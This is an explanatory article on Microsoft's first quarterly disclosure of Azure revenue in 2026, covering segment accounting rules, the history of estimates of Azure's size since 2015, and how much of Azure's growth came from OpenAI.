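# Microsoft's first quarterly disclosure of Azure revenue

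## How Microsoft reports its businesses, and what Azure is

Azure is the cloud computing business of Microsoft, the US software company. On 2 September 2026 Microsoft announced that it would publish Azure's revenue in dollars every quarter, and reported $29.4 billion for April to June 2026. Until then it had given investors Azure's quarterly growth rate without the revenue figure. The dollar figure lets them compare Azure directly with its main rivals at Amazon and Google (Nellis, *Microsoft to reveal Azure cloud sales in financial reporting shift*, 2026).

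A growth rate alone doesn't show how much revenue a business has added. Growth of 40% adds $4 billion to a $10 billion business and $12 billion to a $30 billion one. The missing revenue figure mattered more once investors began to treat Azure as the main gauge of Microsoft's AI business. Analysts had long had too little information to value Azure precisely, according to 杨 in *微软财报大变革*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

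### What Azure sells

Azure's customers rent computing services that Microsoft runs from data centres around the world. They can rent computing power, storage and networking and install their own software (infrastructure as a service). They can also have Microsoft run the operating system, database or AI model, and build their own applications on it (platform as a service). In both cases Microsoft mostly bills by use. A retailer can rent extra machines for December and stop renting them in January. A software company can send text to an AI model and pay according to how much the model processes. Microsoft names consumption of these two kinds of service as the main influence on Azure's revenue in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June 2026.

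Companies buy Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word, Excel and Teams, by the seat, meaning one paid user under a subscription. Revenue is therefore roughly the number of seats times the price of each. Microsoft publishes growth rates for both seats and revenue, so outsiders can estimate how fast revenue per seat is growing. In the year to June 2026, commercial seats grew 6% and commercial cloud revenue grew 17%. Since 1.17 ÷ 1.06 is about 1.10, revenue per seat rose by around 10%, partly because of exchange rates. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for Azure, because Microsoft's regular metrics don't include a count of machine hours or AI usage.

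Microsoft also recognises revenue from the two models at different times. It generally invoices multi-year volume licences annually in advance and recognises the revenue evenly over the period. It recognises metered revenue when the customer uses the service. A subscription business therefore starts each quarter with much of its revenue already known, while Azure's revenue depends more on how much customers use during the quarter.

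Large customers sign long contracts for cloud services, which Microsoft includes in its order backlog. It calls this backlog its commercial remaining performance obligation, meaning business revenue that is under contract but not yet recognised. The backlog stood at $678 billion on 30 June 2026, up 84% in a year. Most of it had not been billed. Microsoft had $75.7 billion of unearned revenue (invoiced or paid for, but not yet earned) across the whole company, which leaves at least $678 billion − $75.7 billion = $602 billion still to invoice. The backlog is good evidence that customers have signed contracts, but much weaker evidence of the quarter in which Microsoft will recognise the revenue.

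In Microsoft's accounts, the division between Azure and other products does not quite match the division between metered services and those sold by seat. Up to June 2026, the published growth rate covered "Azure and other cloud services", which included GitHub, a service for storing and sharing program code. GitHub counts its paying users in seats. The September announcement moved GitHub and some smaller products out of that category.

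### Which figures come with a profit

A US company reports revenue at several levels, and the detail about profit runs out quickly on the way down. The whole company has a full income statement. Below it come reportable segments, the parts for which a company must publish revenue and profit separately. Product and service lines split the revenue more finely, with no profit attached. Metrics are figures that management selects to show how a business is doing, often only a growth rate. The annual report for fiscal 2026, which still used Microsoft's old structure, had these figures around Azure:

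| Level | Example | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | Microsoft | $331.8 billion | Operating income of $155.2 billion |
| Reportable segment | Intelligent Cloud | $137.8 billion | Operating income of $57.0 billion |
| Product and service line | Server products and cloud services | $129.4 billion | None |
| Metric | Azure and other cloud services | Growth of 41%, no dollars | None |
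| Metric | Microsoft Cloud | $214.4 billion | Gross margin of 66% |

The first four rows are nested, so each is part of the one above it. Microsoft Cloud is instead a total across segments that combines Azure with Microsoft 365 and other business subscriptions.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what a company sold, which for a cloud business includes the cost of running data centres. Operating margin is the share left after also subtracting operating expenses, such as research, marketing and administration. Intelligent Cloud had revenue of $137,791 million and a cost of revenue of $57,876 million, so its gross margin was (137,791 − 57,876) ÷ 137,791 = 58.0%. After a further $22,943 million in operating expenses, its operating income was $56,972 million, an operating margin of 41.3%.

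Neither percentage measures Azure alone, because the segment's costs also include those of server software licences and support contracts, and the 66% for Microsoft Cloud combines Azure with Microsoft 365. In September 2026 Microsoft moved Azure up one reporting level, from a metric to a product and service line, which gave it a dollar revenue figure. Microsoft reports profit only from the next level up, the segment, and Azure's new segment, Agents and Infra, also includes Microsoft 365 and much else.

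### What the accounting rules require

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes US accounting standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, checks how companies apply them. The standard on segments, ASC 280, dates from 1997 and aims to show a company "through management's eyes", as the accounting firm BDO puts it in its guide *Segment Reporting Under ASC 280*. A company must use the divisions by which its top management runs it, rather than divide itself by industry or an official list of products.

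A part of a company is an operating segment if it does business that can earn revenue and incur expenses, if separate financial information exists for it, and if the company's "chief operating decision maker" regularly reviews its results to allocate resources and assess performance. At Microsoft, the chief operating decision maker is the chief executive, Satya Nadella. The chief executive also has this role at about 86% of the large US companies whose reports are covered in *On the Radar*, a publication by Deloitte, which is Microsoft's auditor.

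Size matters only at this stage. A company must report an operating segment separately if the segment's revenue, profit or loss, or assets reach 10% of the combined total, according to PwC's guide to the standard. The reportable segments together must also cover at least 75% of the company's revenue from outside customers.

Azure would easily pass the 10% revenue test if it were an operating segment. Its fiscal 2026 revenue under the new definition was $101.9 billion, which is 30.7% of Microsoft's $331.8 billion and about three times the threshold. But size alone does not make a business an operating segment. If Nadella regularly reviews a profit statement for Agents and Infra as a whole, and only revenue for Azure, then Azure is a product line.

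ASC 280 also requires every company to disclose revenue by product and service, whatever its internal organisation, so that investors have some basis for comparison. This rule covers only revenue, and companies have a fair amount of freedom in how they group their products and services. Up to June 2026 Microsoft reported Azure and its server software licences together in one line of $129.4 billion, and Deloitte gave the accounts a clean audit opinion.

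A separate standard on revenue, ASC 606, encourages more detailed reporting. Companies must split revenue into categories that show how economic factors affect its "nature, amount, timing, and uncertainty", in the rule's words, quoted in PwC's *Revenue disclosures*. According to RevenueHub, an online guide to the standard, the FASB gives examples of categories, including type of product, region, contract length and sales channel, but lets each company choose its own. One could argue that metered cloud revenue should be reported separately from licence revenue because its timing and uncertainty differ, but the standard doesn't require this.

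In the most recent change, the FASB voted six to one in November 2023 to require more detail on segment expenses. Lugo's *FASB Publishes New Segment Expense Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* describes this as the biggest change to those requirements in 25 years. The rule took effect for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2023, so it first applied to Microsoft in the year starting July 2024. Like the rest of ASC 280, it bases disclosure on the information that the chief operating decision maker regularly receives. Companies disclose the significant expenses in that information "rather than prescribed expense categories", according to EY's *A closer look at the FASB's new segment disclosure requirements* (2024). Microsoft discloses two for each segment, cost of revenue and operating expenses.

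### How much room this leaves

Companies have quite a lot of discretion over how they report their segments, because nearly everything depends on what information goes to the chief executive and how the company organises it. KPMG's *Segment reporting* (2023) warns that this approach calls for "many judgments", starting with who the decision maker is.

The test in ASC 280 is whether the head of Microsoft regularly reviews a business's profit to allocate resources. Nadella may look at the profit of Azure, which has $100 billion in revenue, without reviewing it regularly for that purpose. Microsoft can also argue that a profit for Azure alone would mean little, because its businesses share data centres, AI models and sales staff. It already divides some of these costs among its segments by formula, often in proportion to gross margin, and Azure's profit would depend heavily on the formula. Nadella's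 note to investors in Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), which announced the change, said the new segments reflect "how the business is operating, how we allocate resources", wording very close to that of ASC 280.

If Azure did count as an operating segment, Microsoft could still combine it with another, but only if the two were similar, economically and in other respects. The standard does not define "similar", but Deloitte describes combining segments this way as a high hurdle. Azure and Microsoft 365 would be hard to combine because Azure grew 40% in fiscal 2026 and Microsoft 365 commercial cloud grew 18%, both under the new definitions. Treating all of Agents and Infra as one business from the start avoids the need to show that Azure and Microsoft 365 are similar.

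The asset test also depends on internal reporting. PwC advises that the test may not apply where the decision maker does not review assets. Data centres make Azure expensive, and Microsoft had $475.5 billion of long-lived assets in June 2026, but it does not allocate assets to segments in its internal reports and considers it impracticable to identify depreciation by segment.

SEC staff often ask companies how they identified and combined their segments and whether their product disclosures are adequate, according to a guide from EY (2026). Companies therefore can't report however they like, but the rules are loose enough that Microsoft could give Azure no dollar figure in one quarter's accounts and its own line in the next, with the business unchanged. 杨 reported that Jonathan Neilson, who heads investor relations at Microsoft, attributed the timing to Azure's size and scale and called it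 the right moment for more transparency.

### Reading the growth rates

Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. The June quarter of 2026 is therefore the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 (FY26), and FY27 began on 1 July 2026. The fourth quarter tends to be the company's strongest because customers sign more multi-year contracts then. This is one reason growth rates compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

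Such comparisons are unreliable when a definition changes, so a company that changes its segments also publishes restated figures, which recalculate past periods on the new basis. Restating here only moves the same revenue between categories and does not correct an error. Microsoft's total revenue for the June quarter was $90,007 million before and after the restatement. Azure's growth in that quarter was 43% under the old definition and 42% under the new one.

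Exchange rates distort growth too. Take a company that sells $100 million in the United States and €100 million in Europe, at a time when one euro is worth $1.00. Its revenue is $200 million. A year later both businesses have grown by 10%, and the euro has risen to $1.10:

- As reported: $110 million + (€110 million × 1.10) = $231 million, growth of 15.5%.
- In constant currency: $110 million + (€110 million × 1.00) = $220 million, growth of 10%.

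The constant-currency rate measures how much more customers bought, or paid in their own currencies. The gap between reported and constant-currency growth can vary a good deal between products. In the March 2026 quarter, on restated figures, Azure grew 40% as reported and 39% in constant currency, while the corresponding rates for Microsoft 365 commercial cloud were 20% and 16%.

### Filed and furnished documents

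A company can either file a document with the SEC or furnish it. If the company files it, Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets investors who relied on a false or misleading statement in the document sue for their losses. Companies can also include filed reports in the documents they use to sell new securities, where liability is stricter. If a company only furnishes a document, Section 18 does not apply, and the contents do not become part of those sales documents unless the company expressly includes them. The general ban on securities fraud covers both filed and furnished documents.

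Microsoft files its annual reports with the SEC, and auditors examine the accounts in them. It furnished its September announcement instead, which carries less legal liability than filing. The announcement was a slide presentation with two years of restated quarterly figures for Azure and no audit opinion. Microsoft also said it would use the new product and service lines in its SEC filings from then on, so Azure's quarterly revenue is subject to the heavier liability for filed documents from FY27.

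## 2015 to July 2026: from growth rates to annual totals

In April 2015 Amazon first published revenue and profit for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Five months later Microsoft reorganised its own accounts and reported a growth rate for Azure but no dollar figure, a practice it largely kept until September 2026. Over that period, investors could gauge Azure's size from a combined cloud total (which included Office 365), analysts' estimates, a number from a court document and, from July 2025, two rounded annual totals for Azure.

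### Amazon and Microsoft in 2015

AWS was nearly nine years old when Amazon disclosed its results. Until then everyone knew it was huge, but Fortune (2015) described the details as scarce. Amazon had counted AWS in a category called "Other", which brought in $5.39 billion in 2014, according to AWSInsider (2015). The company had also said that customers' usage of AWS was growing by about 90% a year.

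The first accounts showed revenue growing much more slowly than usage. Amazon (2015) reported AWS sales of $1,566 million for January to March, up 49% from $1,050 million a year earlier. Falling prices are one likely reason for the difference.

Amazon made AWS a reportable segment, so it had to publish a profit too. AWS had operating income of $265 million on revenue of $1,566 million, a margin of 265 ÷ 1,566 = 16.9%. Investors learned that AWS brought in 7% of Amazon's sales but 265 ÷ 706 = 37.5% of the combined operating income of the company's three segments. These segment profits exclude the cost of paying staff in shares, which makes them somewhat higher than they would be with all costs included.

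Microsoft went a different way. On 28 September 2015 Microsoft (2015) announced three segments for the fiscal year that had begun in July:

- Productivity and Business Processes held Office and Dynamics, a line of business software.
- Intelligent Cloud held Azure, Windows Server, the SQL Server database, other server software and enterprise services.
- More Personal Computing held Windows, devices such as Surface and phones, Xbox, and search.

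The new segments replaced six earlier ones. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2015), Microsoft made the change to align its accounts with how its chief executive talked about the business, as the accounting rules require. None of the six earlier segments had been devoted to Azure either, so the company didn't withdraw an Azure figure in 2015. It could have introduced one then, but it grouped Azure with server software instead.

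Microsoft published its first results in the new format on 22 October 2015. *Earnings Release FY16 Q1* (2015) reported revenue of $5,892 million and operating income of $2,400 million for Intelligent Cloud. For Azure, it stated only that revenue and computing usage had "more than doubled" in a year, without giving an exact growth rate.

Some critics objected that the larger segments hid results elsewhere in the company. Under the old structure, readers could see that Xbox and Surface hardware together earned a gross margin of 22% on $1.9 billion of revenue in the June quarter. CIO's *Microsoft reshuffles into 3 businesses for financial reporting* pointed out that the new structure put that hardware in the same segment as Windows, which has much higher margins, so a loss on Surface would no longer show.

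Microsoft soon gave more precise growth rates for Azure, but executives would not discuss its size. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2016, when Azure's latest growth rate was 140%, people asked finance chief Amy Hood how much of the revenue was new business. If existing customers were moving from Microsoft software on their own machines to its cloud, some of Azure's growth would replace licence sales. *Microsoft CFO Sidesteps Cloud Profit Questions* (Darrow, 2016) reports that Hood replied, "I focus on overall growth". She had a point, since many customers used both their own machines and the cloud, for example by running SQL Server in-house and backing up the data to Azure. But investors still could not tell how big Azure was or where its growth came from.

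### The run rate, and Ballmer's complaint

Microsoft published one dollar figure for its cloud business in those years, the "commercial cloud annualized revenue run rate". A run rate is revenue from a short recent period projected over a full year. The figure passed $8 billion in July 2015, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY15 Q4* (2015), and $8.2 billion in October. The October figure works out to about $0.68 billion a month (8.2 ÷ 12). Microsoft aimed to reach a run rate of $20 billion by 2018.

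Microsoft's run rate of $8.2 billion a year was a poor guide to Azure because it also included Office 365 and Dynamics CRM Online, an online service for managing customer relationships. For the same reason, it wasn't directly comparable with AWS's revenue, which came to $6.3 billion a year based on its first published quarter ($1,566 million × 4). The AWS figure covered rented computing and related services, while much of Microsoft's came from subscriptions to Word, Excel and email.

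The growth rates suggest that Azure was the smaller part of the commercial cloud. In the October results, Azure had more than doubled, while Office 365 revenue had grown by nearly 70% in constant currency and the commercial cloud run rate by almost 70%. If Azure had made up half of the total a year earlier, the total would have grown by about (100 + 70) ÷ 2 = 85% or more. Because the total grew at about the same rate as Office 365, it probably consisted mostly of Office 365. This inference is rough because exchange rates affected the figures differently and Microsoft gave no separate revenue for Dynamics CRM Online.

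A run rate also overstates a growing business's revenue over the past year, because it applies the latest and highest level of sales to all twelve months. For example, Microsoft Cloud, a later and broader total, passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in fiscal 2022, according to Microsoft's *Annual Report 2022* (2022). OnMSFT reports that its actual revenue for that year was $91 billion, and that the total had come to include products such as LinkedIn subscriptions and GitHub.

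The best-known critic of the run rate was Steve Ballmer, Nadella's predecessor as chief executive. Ballmer owned more than 333 million of Microsoft's 7,986 million shares (4.2%) and was its largest individual shareholder. On 2 December 2015, at the annual shareholder meeting in Bellevue, Washington, he told Dina Bass of Bloomberg that using a run rate was "bullshit". He said of cloud revenue, "if they talk about it as key to the company, they should report it". CRN's *Microsoft Ex-CEO Ballmer Wants More Transparency On Performance Of Cloud, Hardware Businesses* also quotes his demand that Microsoft "report the revenue, not the run rate".

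Ballmer also wanted profit margins, according to GeekWire, and Redmond Magazine's *The Schwartz Report* (2015) reported that he said he could not even guess the real figures. Microsoft met only part of this complaint in 2026, when it published Azure's revenue but not its profit. Yet Ballmer himself had not separated out Azure when he reorganised the accounts in 2013.

Ballmer had already raised the matter with the company privately, without success. *Microsoft Finds an Unlikely, Vocal Critic* (Reisinger, 2015) quotes a reply from Chris Suh, then head of investor relations, who welcomed Ballmer's "input and feedback" but promised nothing. By October 2016 Microsoft's share price was at a record high and Ballmer was praising Nadella's cloud strategy (Fortune, 2016). Investors were happy, so Microsoft had little reason to disclose more.

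Google's parent company, Alphabet, began to report revenue for Google Cloud in 2020, which left Azure as the only one of the three large US cloud platforms without a published revenue figure. Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue* notes that Alphabet's figure combines Google's rented computing services with subscriptions to Workspace, its rival to Microsoft 365. The figure is therefore closer in scope to Microsoft Cloud, which had a published dollar total, than to Azure. Only Amazon reported revenue and profit for a business made up mainly of cloud infrastructure.

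### How outsiders estimated Azure

Growth rates fix the shape of a revenue series but not its level. Revenue after several years is the starting revenue multiplied by each year's growth factor:

Revenue in year n = starting revenue × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ)

Microsoft published the values of g and not the starting revenue. Its growth rates for "Azure and other cloud services", which Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* lists, were 34% for fiscal 2025 and 41% for fiscal 2026. Any starting point fits them:

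| Assumed FY24 revenue | FY25 (× 1.34) | FY26 (× 1.41) |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $53.6 billion | $75.6 billion |
| $56 billion | $75.0 billion | $105.8 billion |
| $70 billion | $93.8 billion | $132.3 billion |

A reliable dollar figure for any one year (an anchor) is enough to choose between the rows. If the anchor is 10% too high, every other year's figure will be 10% too high as well. Rounding matters much less. A published growth rate of 35% could be anything from 34.5% to 35.5%, which shifts revenue by at most about 0.4% (0.5 ÷ 135) for each year of growth applied.

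Quarterly revenue is harder to estimate than annual revenue. Microsoft compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so its growth rates link one June quarter to the next, but not a March quarter to the June quarter after it. This produces four separate series, each of which needs a known revenue figure for one of its quarters. An analyst with only an annual total has to assume how the revenue was spread over the year.

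Analysts knew that Azure's revenue had to be less than that of Intelligent Cloud, the segment that included it, which had revenue of $75.3 billion in fiscal 2022. For a closer estimate, they had to subtract guesses for Windows Server, SQL Server and support contracts, or extrapolate from surveys and leaks.

The results varied a good deal. When Microsoft's annual revenue was roughly $150 billion, theCUBE Research estimated that Azure's quarterly revenue had passed $7 billion for the first time and made up 19% of the company's total. Four such quarters would come to $28 billion. Microsoft's growth rate for Azure and other cloud services was 45% in fiscal 2022, so if $28 billion was about right for the year before, fiscal 2022 revenue would have been 28 × 1.45 = $40.6 billion.

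Other estimates for fiscal 2022 were lower. A December 2022 CNBC article, republished by Newsio, listed estimates of $37.5 billion from Bank of America, $33.9 billion from the investment bank Cowen and $32.3 billion from UBS. The article mainly reported on an internal Google document that put Azure's "consumption revenue", meaning what customers paid for metered use, at under $29 billion.

Google's staff had built their estimate in steps:

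1. They took Azure's consumption revenue from large US companies, which had appeared in a leaked Microsoft presentation reported by Insider.
2. They extended it to the rest of the world using Microsoft's statement that about 51% of its total revenue came from US customers.
3. They added other groups of customers, such as the public sector and regulated industries, with the help of market data from the research firm Gartner and others.
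4. For costs, they assumed that 65,000 people worked wholly or mainly on Azure.

The second step assumes that Azure's sales had the same geographic spread as those of Windows and Office. The method would overstate Azure's revenue abroad if Azure was still stronger in the United States than Microsoft's older products, or understate it if Azure was weaker there. Google also had an interest in a low figure for Azure, because it put Google's own cloud business closer to second place.

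The document's profit estimate was even more doubtful. Google calculated that Azure had made an operating loss of almost $3 billion in fiscal 2022, a margin of about −10%. Derrick Wood, the Cowen analyst, said there was "no way" the loss was so large and put the margin above 30%. On revenue of around $30 billion, that difference of roughly 40 percentage points is about $12 billion a year. Microsoft's growth rates and segment totals constrained revenue estimates, but to estimate profit, analysts had to decide how much of the shared cost of staff and data centres to assign to Azure.

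Google's staff and the analysts also measured slightly different things. At that time "Azure and other cloud services" included subscription products such as Power BI (for analysing business data) and Enterprise Mobility and Security (for managing employees' devices and accounts). According to the Google document, analysts were including some of the revenue from these products, on which Google's staff estimated gross margins above 80%. The difference in definition therefore accounted for part of the gap in both revenue and profit.

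### The figure in the Activision case

In the last week of June 2023, some internal Microsoft documents appeared without proper redaction on the website of a court in San Francisco, then disappeared. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, was in that court trying to stop Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. The Information, a technology news site, had seen the documents and reported that Azure's revenue was about half that of AWS in the year to June 2022.

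In the document, dated June 2022, Nadella told Microsoft's board that the cloud server business within Azure would bring in $34 billion in the twelve months ending that month, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft's Cloud Server Business in 2022 Was Less Than Half of AWS* (2023). That was 47% of the $72 billion AWS reported for the same period. The $34 billion was a forecast, but Nadella made it with the year almost over, so the final result can't have been very different. The evidence is reasonably good, though it rests on one news organisation, The Information, which was the source for the other outlets that published the number.

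The estimates from December 2022 compare with it as follows:

| Estimate for FY22 | Revenue | Compared with $34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $37.5 billion | 10% higher |
| Cowen | $33.9 billion | About the same |
| UBS | $32.3 billion | 5% lower |
| Google | Under $29 billion | At least 15% lower |

Wall Street's estimates had been close, and those of Google's staff had been too low. But headlines described the $34 billion as disappointing, as in SiliconANGLE's *Court filing shows Microsoft Azure generated lower-than-expected $34B in revenue in 2022* (2023). The disappointment came mainly from estimates of market share. Microsoft put its own share of the cloud server market at 16% and that of AWS at 38%, while Gartner estimated 21% and 39%, according to CRN's *2022 Microsoft Azure Revenue Less Than Estimated, Half That Of AWS*.

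Microsoft's percentages don't quite match the revenue figures. If $72 billion is 38% of the market, the whole market is worth about $189.5 billion (72 ÷ 0.38), but if $34 billion is 16%, it is worth $212.5 billion (34 ÷ 0.16). Rounding is too small to explain the difference, so the shares probably covered a different period or a slightly different set of services.

The accuracy of Wall Street's estimates is also harder to judge because they may have covered different products from Nadella's $34 billion. His figure left out subscription software, which made it directly comparable with AWS's revenue. Google's staff believed the banks' estimates included Power BI and Enterprise Mobility and Security. If so, Cowen's $33.9 billion estimate covered more products than Nadella's figure and should have been higher.

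Microsoft's later disclosures allow a rough check of the $34 billion figure for fiscal 2022. Azure's revenue was more than $75 billion in fiscal 2025, so it would have had to grow by at least (75 ÷ 34)^(1/3) − 1 = 30% a year, which is plausible for a business that grew 34% in the last of those years. This suggests that $34 billion was about right, but the evidence is weak, because Bank of America's figure would require growth of 26% a year and Google's 37%, and neither rate is implausible.

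The episode led to new calls for disclosure. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that Microsoft was "not obliged to share Azure revenue" but that customers and investors would appreciate it. He was concerned that large software companies had sometimes been creative about which products they credited with revenue, although there was no suggestion that Microsoft had done this. The document also showed that Microsoft had a revenue figure for its infrastructure business in 2022 and that the board received it. The company could have published an annual figure three years before it first did, in July 2025.

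### August 2024: subscription products leave Azure

In August 2024 Microsoft removed Power BI and Enterprise Mobility and Security, the two products that Google's staff had complained about, from "Azure and other cloud services". Microsoft wanted to put more emphasis on consumption-based revenue, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is changing how it reports some results to focus on cloud*. At the same time, Microsoft moved some services from Intelligent Cloud and some commercial Windows products from More Personal Computing into the segment that held Office. Microsoft's results for fiscal 2026 still list search advertising under More Personal Computing, so TechRadar must be mistaken in reporting that revenue from it moved into Azure.

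A change like this can raise the growth rate without any customer buying more. Suppose a line has revenue of $100 million, of which $80 million comes from metered services growing 35% a year and $20 million from subscriptions growing 10%:

- Before the change: (80 × 1.35) + (20 × 1.10) = 108 + 22 = $130 million, growth of 30%.
- After the change: 80 × 1.35 = $108 million, growth of 35%.

Removing subscription products from Microsoft's Azure category in 2024 probably made the category smaller and its growth appear faster. Google's staff had estimated that Azure's consumption revenue grew by about 61% in fiscal 2020 and 50% in fiscal 2022, while Microsoft's published rates for the wider category were 56% and 45%. If those estimates were right, the subscription products had lowered the published rate by about five percentage points in both years.

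After the change, analysts could no longer accurately update an earlier estimate of Azure revenue by applying the new growth rate. An analyst in the example above who applied the new 35% rate to the old $100 million base would get $135 million. That is too high for the old definition ($130 million) and 25% too high for the new one ($108 million). To correct the estimate, the analyst would need to know how much revenue Microsoft had removed from the Azure line, but Microsoft gave no dollar figure for Azure before or after the change.

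The new definition had merit because metered services and per-seat subscriptions behave differently, and combining them makes it harder to assess either. It also brought Azure closer to AWS in scope, though it still included GitHub and so wasn't purely metered. Some observers were concerned that Microsoft could use the reorganisation to obscure the condition of Windows and Office.

### $75 billion and $100 billion

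After ten years of reporting growth rates for Azure, Microsoft gave its first annual revenue figure, more than $75 billion, with its results for the year to June 2025. Fortune (2025) called the announcement a "revelation". Revenue had grown 34% that year, so outsiders could calculate that it was at least about $56 billion (75 ÷ 1.34) in fiscal 2024.

The revenue figure didn't become a regular disclosure. Three months later, Microsoft reported 40% growth for Azure in the September quarter but gave no revenue figure. In *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*, Foley (2025) wrote that Microsoft "rarely discusses Azure revenue figures". Microsoft had also stopped saying how many percentage points of Azure's growth came from AI.

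Microsoft gave its second annual figure for Azure revenue on 29 July 2026, when Nadella said on the earnings call that "Azure surpassed $100 billion, up 41%" (Microsoft, 2026).

Comparing the two rounded milestones gives the wrong growth rate, because 100 ÷ 75 = 1.33, or growth of 33%, which is eight percentage points below the official 41%. 杨 reported growth of about 33% on this basis in September 2026. *Microsoft's cloud just hit a new milestone* (Gerut, 2026) combined the official rate with the rounded figures, describing Azure as "rising 41% over last year's $75 billion" to pass $100 billion. Those numbers are also inconsistent, because a 41% rise from $75 billion gives $105.75 billion.

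The explanation is that Microsoft said revenue "surpassed" each figure, so both are minimums. The growth rate shows that revenue exceeded the fiscal 2026 minimum by more than the fiscal 2025 one. Fiscal 2025 revenue was more than $75 billion, and a growth rate published as 41% could have been rounded up from as low as 40.5%, so fiscal 2026 revenue was more than 75 × 1.405 = $105.4 billion.

Azure added $25 billion of revenue in a year according to the rounded figures, but at least $30.4 billion ($75 billion × 0.405) according to the official growth rate, a difference of at least $5.4 billion.

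Azure's fiscal 2026 revenue was most likely between $105 billion and $110 billion under the definition then in use, since Microsoft would presumably have announced $110 billion if Azure had reached it. The $101.9 billion that Microsoft later published for the same year is lower because it uses the narrower definition of September 2026.

By the end of July 2026, an outsider could make a fair estimate of Azure's revenue for a single quarter from its annual revenue of $105.75 billion and annual growth of 41%. If Azure grew at a steady pace from quarter to quarter, its quarterly growth was 1.41^(1/4) − 1 = 9.0%. Counting the September quarter as 1 makes the next three 1.090, 1.187 and 1.294, for a total of 4.571. The June quarter's share of the year is then 1.294 ÷ 4.571 = 28.3%, which gives 105.75 × 0.283 = $29.9 billion.

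Five weeks later, Microsoft reported Azure revenue of $29.4 billion for the June quarter. The estimate was within 2% of that, partly by luck, because the official figure leaves out GitHub and other products that the estimate includes. Microsoft had already given two annual dollar figures for Azure, and a third dollar figure had come out in court, but the $29.4 billion was the first quarterly figure it had published. The company committed to reporting the same line every quarter from then on.

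## October 2025 to August 2026: how much of Azure's growth came from OpenAI

Azure's revenue grew by $29.3 billion in fiscal 2026 under the new definition, and roughly half of that probably came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI runs much of its business on Azure, and Microsoft owns about a quarter of the company. In July 2026 Microsoft published its annual revenue from OpenAI for the first time. The total was $24.1 billion, but Microsoft did not say how much of this counted as Azure revenue or what the figure had been a year earlier.

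### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing power and model development costs, and also gives Microsoft a share of its revenue, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent*.

The payments for computing power most resemble an ordinary Azure sale. ChatGPT uses processors in a data centre every time it answers a question, so OpenAI's bill rises with use. Development costs come earlier, when OpenAI trains a new model on large numbers of chips for weeks or months. These costs depend more on its research plans than on its customers.

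Microsoft doesn't have to supply any extra computing to earn the revenue share, so $1 billion of it is nearly all profit. To earn $1 billion from computing, Microsoft must pay for chips, buildings and electricity. The mix of the two therefore matters a good deal for Azure's profitability, but Microsoft published only the total. Much of that total is OpenAI's computing bill, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*.

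### The October 2025 agreement and the April 2026 revision

Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI in a blog post on 28 October 2025, which it furnished to the SEC. On its earnings call the next day, Microsoft (2025) listed the main terms:

- OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services.
- OpenAI would go on paying a share of its revenue through 2030, or until it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as people at most work.
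- Azure would remain the only cloud through which other companies' software could connect to OpenAI's models, for the same period.
- Microsoft extended its rights to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

At the fiscal 2026 rate of $24.1 billion a year, OpenAI would need about 10.4 years to spend the $250 billion it committed to Azure. Its purchases of Azure services alone would take longer to reach that total, because the $24.1 billion also includes revenue-share payments. The commitment makes sense only if OpenAI's use of Azure keeps growing quickly.

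Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) describes the relationship since then as less exclusive, but still lists the $250 billion of additional Azure purchases. If OpenAI is freer to take new business to other clouds, Azure depends more on the purchases already under contract.

### OpenAI's share of the order backlog

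The agreement changed Microsoft's order backlog almost at once:

| Date | Total backlog | Growth in a year | Growth without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $392 billion | 51% | Not given |
| 31 December 2025 | $625 billion | 110% | 28% |
| 31 March 2026 | $627 billion | 99% | 26% |
| 30 June 2026 | $678 billion | 84% | 25% |

The September 2025 backlog excludes the $250 billion commitment that OpenAI signed in October. On the call about the December quarter, Microsoft (2026) said that approximately 45% of its $625 billion backlog came from OpenAI. That is about $281 billion.

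The backlog rose by $233 billion in those three months, less than the OpenAI commitment alone, even though Anthropic, a rival AI company, also made a large commitment that quarter. The figures are compatible because Microsoft turns part of the backlog into revenue every quarter and deducts reserves from the total it reports.

By June 2026 OpenAI's share had probably fallen. Microsoft didn't repeat the percentage on its July call, but its growth rates allow a rough range:

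- Lowest: the backlog a year earlier was 678 ÷ 1.84 = $368 billion. If none of that came from OpenAI, other customers' contracts had grown to 368 × 1.25 = $460 billion. That leaves $218 billion for OpenAI, or 32% of the total. Any OpenAI contracts in the earlier figure would raise this.
- Highest: if OpenAI's contracts were still worth $281 billion, its share was 281 ÷ 678 = 41%.

The upper figure assumes that OpenAI made no big new commitments after December. This seems likely, since the total barely changed in the March quarter and Microsoft attributed all of the June quarter's increase to customers other than "frontier model companies" (developers of the most advanced AI models).

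OpenAI therefore made up close to a third of the backlog, if not more, but a much smaller share of current revenue. Microsoft expected to recognise only about 30% of the whole backlog as revenue within twelve months.

### The $24.1 billion disclosure

In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Microsoft (2026) disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, and $6.0 billion that OpenAI still owed on 30 June. Microsoft published these figures under ASC 850, the US accounting standard on related parties, because its stake of about 25% makes OpenAI a related party. Companies with ownership ties may agree on prices or terms that unrelated companies would not, so investors need to know how much business they do together.

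Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher cited by The Next Web, suggested that the timing might be connected to OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market.

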